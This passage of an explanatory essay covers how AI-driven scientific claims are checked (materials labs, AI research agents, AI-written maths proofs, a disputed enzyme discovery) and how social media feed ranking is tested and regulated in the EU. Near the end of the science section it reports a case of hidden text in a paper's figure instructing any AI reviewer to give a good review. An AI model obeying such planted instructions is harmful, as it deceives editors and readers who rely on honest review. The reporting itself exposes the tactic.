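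These energies describe a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. A crystal can pass the test even if nobody knows how to make it, and some useful materials fail it. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite. The best support for GNoME's predictions is that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

In 2024 the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's list of predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also thought DeepMind should have called its predictions compounds rather than materials, because a material must have a demonstrated use. These criticisms don't undermine the energy calculations, but they make the figure of 2.2 million a poor measure of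 how much GNoME discovered.

### How A-Lab's 41 new compounds became 36

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, used robots to make compounds by mixing and heating powders, while machine-learning tools planned the experiments and interpreted the results. Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and more than a dozen co-authors described the system in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023). According to Chemistry World, they reported that it ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. At 58 compounds every 17 days, one such lab would need about 300 years to attempt GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals.

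A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern, so the software could compare a powder's pattern with the expected one. The test is quick, but an unfamiliar pattern can come from either a new material or a mixture of two crystal structures, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University.

Leeman and colleagues (2024) concluded that A-Lab had found no new materials. They argued that many of its products were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. A-Lab's predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions can produce almost the same X-ray pattern.

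The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say they had used "novel" to mean new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 compounds, with the other four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data. If that compound no longer counts as an attempt, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of novel ones.

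Helix reports that the re-analysis found a 12% misattribution rate. That figure seems to count all five compounds that are no longer confirmed, although the correction lists four of them only as inconclusive. The 36 confirmed compounds are still decent evidence that a robot can plan and carry out a synthesis, but much weaker evidence that AI can find new materials, which is the claim that made the original paper famous.

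### Data leakage

The compound that A-Lab dropped for being in the training data is an example of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information that it wouldn't have in real use. Getting this compound right was therefore not evidence that the model could handle an unfamiliar one. Leakage had little effect on A-Lab's results, but it can account for most of a model's apparent success, as it may have done for some predictions of how drugs bind to proteins.

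Leakage is often harder to spot than this. In a 2023 survey, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars. Some studies had reported that complex machine-learning models were far more accurate than older statistical methods. But researchers had used the test data as well as the training data to fill the many gaps in the historical records.

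Suppose a country's economic growth figure is missing for a year in which war broke out. If researchers fill the gap with a typical value from other war years, the figure becomes a clue that there was a war. Nobody forecasting next year's wars would have that clue. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors they found, the complex models did no better than the older methods.

Their survey counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. It covers only papers in which someone had already looked for leakage and found it, so the count doesn't show how common leakage is.

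Leakage is harder to rule out with general-purpose models because outsiders usually can't inspect their training data. One solution, used in the New York study of medical chatbots, is to test the models on unpublished questions.

### Two research projects run by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a computer for writing and running code, and can work for long periods without instructions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, one about controlling the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that analyse tables of data.

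The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for a leading conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with a fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the agents would fail, nine expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

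Their scientific judgement was much worse. They started with sensible ideas, similar to those the authors had first tried, but abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

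AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the research. But they do seem to have been honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results, and the agents gave up more attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

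Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

A more obvious test would have been to submit the papers anonymously to a conference, as some developers have done. The system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviews are inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers in a second round. AI-written papers also cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If a weak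 paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted ten would have an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics suits AI agents better than open-ended research, because its questions are often already stated precisely and a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased general-purpose model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

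International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions claims of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known open problem in computer science, and of progress towards the Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, mostly to repair proofs or correct and clarify statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

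These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because experts had not yet read most of the others. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results that no computer has checked. About 42% of the main results came with a version that a computer can check.

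Mathematicians also disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Another mathematician couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems, and a proof that is so hard to follow may be of little use for now even if it is correct.

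Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI has said how many it tried, but mathematicians would need the list to learn which kinds of problem the model can handle. The list would also help them judge how much to trust a new result that nobody has checked.

As with A-Lab, it isn't always clear what counts as new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

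### What a computer can check in a proof

The computer-checked results use Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel is extremely narrow. It doesn't learn from data, and it applies the same checks whoever wrote the proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude's help. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper. The organisation that develops Lean said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

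In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) lists four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posed about such proofs:

- Does the theorem in the code match the theorem mathematicians have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

A person has to answer the first question, but for the Riemann Hypothesis this means reading a short statement and its definitions rather than 17 million lines. Computers can do most of the rest. The Lean community ran the proof through several independent checkers to guard against bugs, and used an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers have been formally proved never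 to accept an incorrect proof.

On the same day, another mathematician announced Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that mathematicians were still working through the draft. Alpöge's proof, which no human could read, therefore gained acceptance much faster than Masullo's. But the Lean check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Written versions of Alpöge's argument run to more than 250,000 pages, and he says he hopes to simplify it.

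A Lean certificate applies only to the code, so readers can't assume that Lean has checked the argument in the accompanying paper. In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, with a supporting Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the code doesn't match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution.

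A verified theorem may also be weaker than its announcement suggests. In October, OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, and a committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves a weak form of existence that the official problem statement specifically excludes. If he is right, the company's claim would be misleading even if the code has no errors.

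Lean also doesn't check whose ideas a proof uses. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about the academic rigour of ten results that OpenAI released in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and says its model generated the arguments. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

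### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic faced a similar complaint in biology after it announced on 23 September 2026 that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for a closer look.

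One agent found a series of short DNA repeats beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. The company's early experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but nobody yet knows what it does.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. The team hadn't published its findings, but had shared key parts of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he raises the possibility that Anthropic trained later models on this material.

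If it did, this would be data leakage. The search would look like an independent discovery, but part of the answer would have been in the training data. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence to the contrary, but outsiders can't inspect the training data to verify Anthropic's account.

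Anthropic acknowledges that other researchers had already identified the reverse transcriptase. It says Claude's contribution was to recognise the pattern around the gene, but Mestre says his team had found that too, more than a year earlier. If both groups found the pattern independently, Anthropic's claim to be first is weaker, but the pattern is more likely to be real.

It is not yet clear whether ART is useful. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Scripps News in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were interesting but didn't demonstrate gene editing. Claude's agents did in under a day what Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months, but finding out what ART does will take laboratory experiments, all of which human scientists still carry out.

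### How the checks compare

The table covers the main ways of checking the claims in materials science and mathematics.

| Check | How fast it is | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | About a day for 17 million lines | The theorem in the code follows from the axioms | A theorem weaker than the one announced, or a paper that doesn't match the code |
| X-ray pattern | A robot laboratory can run about 20 experiments a day | The product is consistent with the expected structure | Mixtures, disordered versions, and whether the compound is already known |
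| Repeated synthesis | Slower, because a second laboratory has to make the compound | The recipe works elsewhere | A wrong identification, if both laboratories rely on the same X-ray test |
| Peer review | Often months | Experts found no fatal flaw | Errors in details that reviewers didn't check |

How reliably a result can be checked seems to matter more here than how narrow the AI is. A-Lab was the narrower system, but its quick X-ray test left room for several interpretations, and it took more than two years to settle what the team could claim. Although Claude is far more general, mathematicians accepted its 17 million lines within a day because a simple, reliable program could check every step.

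A fast check is of little use if it often accepts wrong answers, as A-Lab's software did when it interpreted X-ray patterns very quickly. An ideal check takes little effort and rarely accepts wrong answers, and so far only formal mathematics has one. No program can determine whether a machine-learning paper answers its question well, or what an enzyme does in a living cell.

Even in mathematics, someone has to translate the proof into Lean first. This used to take specialists a long time, but AI can now do much of it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If other proofs need a similar share of extra time, OpenAI could probably have formalised many more of its manuscripts before publishing them. Some would be harder because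 Lean's library doesn't yet cover every area of mathematics.

### Whether reviewers can keep pace

Experts have to read and check results that have no formal proof. About 58% of OpenAI's 372 result families, or roughly 216, had no Lean version of the main result. At one working week each, checking them all would take one expert more than four years. The model spent the equivalent of about three hours on each. Checking could take much longer, since only a few people in the world may understand some of the problems.

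The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power, not scholarship, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. OpenAI says it will pay for workshops and conferences on the results. That may help with the most important results, but experts have limited time, and working through OpenAI's proofs leaves them less of it for other research.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an analysis of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that one in 277 of those published in early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Fake references are often a sign that someone used a language model and didn't check its output. They are among the easiest errors to find, because software can look up every reference, so the rise suggests that many authors and journals don't make even this check.

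AI could do some of the reviewing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewing tool accepted none of their drafts, and human experts agreed the papers were poor. But the study included no good papers, so the tool might reject everything. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of both papers, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, a research sleuth, found a hidden instruction in a paper for any AI reading it to give it a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, so a human reviewer would probably never have seen it. The paper was published, and the journal's publisher later retracted it.

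## How recommending content to consumers differs

Recommender systems, which billions of people use, choose which posts, videos or products to show each user of a website or app. They are narrow AI, since they only produce a ranking. A recommendation has no agreed right answer, unlike a proof, a diagnosis or a protein structure.

### How a feed chooses what to show

*Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that users of X, formerly Twitter, write about 400 million posts a day. Nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of them, so the company's software has to select which ones to show. X is a useful example because it published much of the code for its "For You" feed in August 2026.

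The software first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a much larger pool of everyone else's posts, according to X's documentation. A neural network based on the general-purpose model Grok then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. The responses listed in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* include liking, replying, sharing, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The predictions depend on the user's recent behaviour, such as the last 128 posts they engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

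The software combines the predictions into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a\,P(a)$$

$P(a)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives that action. Blocks and reports have negative weights. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) gives weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The table applies these weights to two invented posts, then reduces the reply weight to 1. It counts only likes and replies.

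| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a friend's dog | 20% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Angry political post | 4% | 4% | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 |

The angry post comes first when replies have a weight of 5, but the dog post comes first when replies have a weight of 1. The order reverses at a weight of about 2.7. The predictions are the same in both cases and could be perfectly calibrated, so the company could not settle which order to use by making the model more accurate.

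Companies change these weights often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows X's code, reports that X changed its weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. By contrast, one update to the retinal program spent months in FDA review.

Users' responses then become new training data. Arguing with an angry post makes the model more likely to show that user similar posts. The data also can't show how people would have reacted to posts that ranked too low for them to see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that publishing the code reveals little about this feedback loop, because the trained models stay private and researchers need experiments to study their effects.

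### How companies test a feed

A company can use stored data to check whether its model predicts clicks. It then usually runs an A/B test, in which it randomly gives some users a new ranking and compares them with everyone else. It can measure clicks and viewing time within days.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts, but its weakness is what the company measures. Platforms earn money from advertising, so they want people to keep using the service. They use engagement as a stand-in for continued use because a model can predict it for each post. Some platforms also track whether users come back over a longer period, or survey them about individual posts.

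Medical researchers normally fix the main outcome in advance, get approval from an ethics board and obtain participants' consent. In the breast-screening trial, the researchers waited two years to count interval cancers. A company can usually run an A/B test without approval from an outside ethics board, choose its own measure of success and never tell users that they took part.

Researchers outside the companies have studied feeds under stricter rules. In the three studies below, they obtained informed consent and approval from a university ethics board, and registered at least their main analyses in advance.

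### Engagement and what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two versions of Twitter for 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

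The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). Users wanted to see the ranked tweets only slightly more (0.06), and wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, engagement was a poor measure of what people said they wanted.

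Asking users doesn't provide a perfect reference standard either. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each person said they wanted, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The study had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

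*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared posts with 715 American users' personal values, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

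Replies may help explain this, because people often reply to posts they disagree with, and X has given replies a lot of weight. If so, arguing with a post would bring more posts like it. However, Epstein and colleagues didn't test this mechanism experimentally. Their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people, and few of the actions were replies.

### A six-month experiment with different rankings

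*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested whether ranking social media feeds differently could make people less hostile to their political opponents. American users of Facebook, Reddit and X installed a browser extension that randomly gave each person either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable outlets with a range of political views.

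The table shows the average effect of the five alternatives among the 9,386 people in the analysis.

| Outcome | Change compared with the usual ranking |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other party (100-point scale) | 1.5 points smaller |
| Time on Facebook | 22 seconds a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 12 seconds a day less |
| Time on X | 19 seconds a day more |
| Users' reported experiences on the platforms | Slightly worse (0.04 standard deviations) |
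| Well-being, news knowledge, support for partisan violence | No clear effect |

The effect on hostility is small, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. The study tested ten main outcomes. If the tests were independent and none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 40%. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although dropout did not differ noticeably between groups. However, an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. But large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that brought back chronological feeds, found no effect on polarisation.

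Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and people who write posts might adapt to a new ranking. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it.

Whether a company would keep the new rankings also depends heavily on what it measures. If it looked only at time spent, it would keep them on X and drop them on Facebook, but if it looked at users' reported experiences, it might drop them on every platform.

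### Six differences

| | Medical diagnosis | Education | Scientific research | Consumer feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses to use it | Usually a hospital or clinic | Usually a school or public authority | The researcher | The user picks the app, and the company picks the ranking |
| Who can overrule it | A clinician, unless the software decides alone | A teacher or marker, if they check | The researcher | The user, mostly after seeing the post |
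| Whether a correct answer exists | Often, such as a biopsy result | Sometimes, such as the answer to a sum | Often, from an experiment or proof | No agreed one |
| How soon an error shows | From minutes to years | From minutes to years | When someone tests the result | Lost clicks show within days, but harm may never be traced to the feed |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly one patient at a time | Mostly one pupil at a time | Mostly the research team, in wasted time | Often many people slightly, and some severely |
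| Whether output changes later data | Sometimes, as with sepsis alerts | Often, since software picks the next problem | Sometimes, since it affects what gets tested | Constantly |

Users have less control over a feed than the table might suggest. They can scroll past a post, mark it "not interested" or, on X, switch to a feed of accounts they follow. But X defaults to the "For You" feed, and Milli and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to get the recommendations they wanted even with such controls.

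Harm that spreads across many people is also hard to detect. Suppose a new ranking causes an eating disorder in one user in 10,000, and 1% of users would have developed one anyway. An A/B test with 100,000 people in each group would find, on average, 1,010 cases with the new ranking and 1,000 without it. That gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, and an engagement test wouldn't count eating disorders anyway. If 100 million people then got the new ranking, 10,000 would develop an eating disorder because of it.

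### Where the contrast breaks down

A feed's effect on the average user is a poor guide to its effect on a vulnerable teenager. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a European Commission press release from November 2026, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more someone watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them TikTok recommends. The Commission considers this a risk to mental health, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

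The experiment by Stray and colleagues found no clear effect on well-being, but it included only adults and tested political and social content, not videos about body image. Recommendations may not be the main cause of rabbit holes on YouTube, since Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme political channels through subscriptions and outside links. Those studies don't settle what happens on TikTok, where the app chooses most of what people watch and some viewers are children.

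Medicine and education have this problem too. Some learning and health apps use points, streaks and reminders to bring people back, and a company can easily mistake frequent use for benefit. In the Turkish tutoring trial, a company that measured only pupils' performance during practice would have concluded that the unrestricted chatbot worked, although it lowered their test scores.

The contrast therefore depends less on the field than on what developers optimise for and how they test the system. A recommender that suggested exercises and had to improve students' results on a later test taken without help would resemble a good tutoring program more than TikTok.

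### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must:

- assess at least once a year whether their services, including their recommenders, create risks such as harm to minors or to mental health
- take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks
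- pay for an independent audit at least once a year
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user

A feed doesn't need a regulator's approval before people use it, unlike the retinal program, which the FDA had to approve. The law requires companies to look for harm and reduce it, which is probably more workable than defining a good recommendation when there is no reference standard.

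A feed without profiling couldn't learn that a particular teenager lingers on sad videos, so it should reduce the risk of rabbit holes. It could still show harmful videos that are widely popular. It also helps only people who choose it, and many users probably never change the default.

The Commission has made three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to the app's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the Commission found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding night-time breaks and changing the recommender. In July it issued findings on the protection of minors.

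According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission's November findings concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed the risk of rabbit holes nor done enough to reduce it. The Commission can establish this without proving that the feed harmed a particular child, but it and TikTok can still disagree about how thorough an assessment has to be.

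TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

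The largest possible fine is a poor guide to what the Commission will impose. The first fine under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was £104 million, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. Enforcement is also slow. More than a year passed between the initial findings against X and the formal decision, according to Jacobs in *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*. A company could change its ranking weights many times in a similar period.
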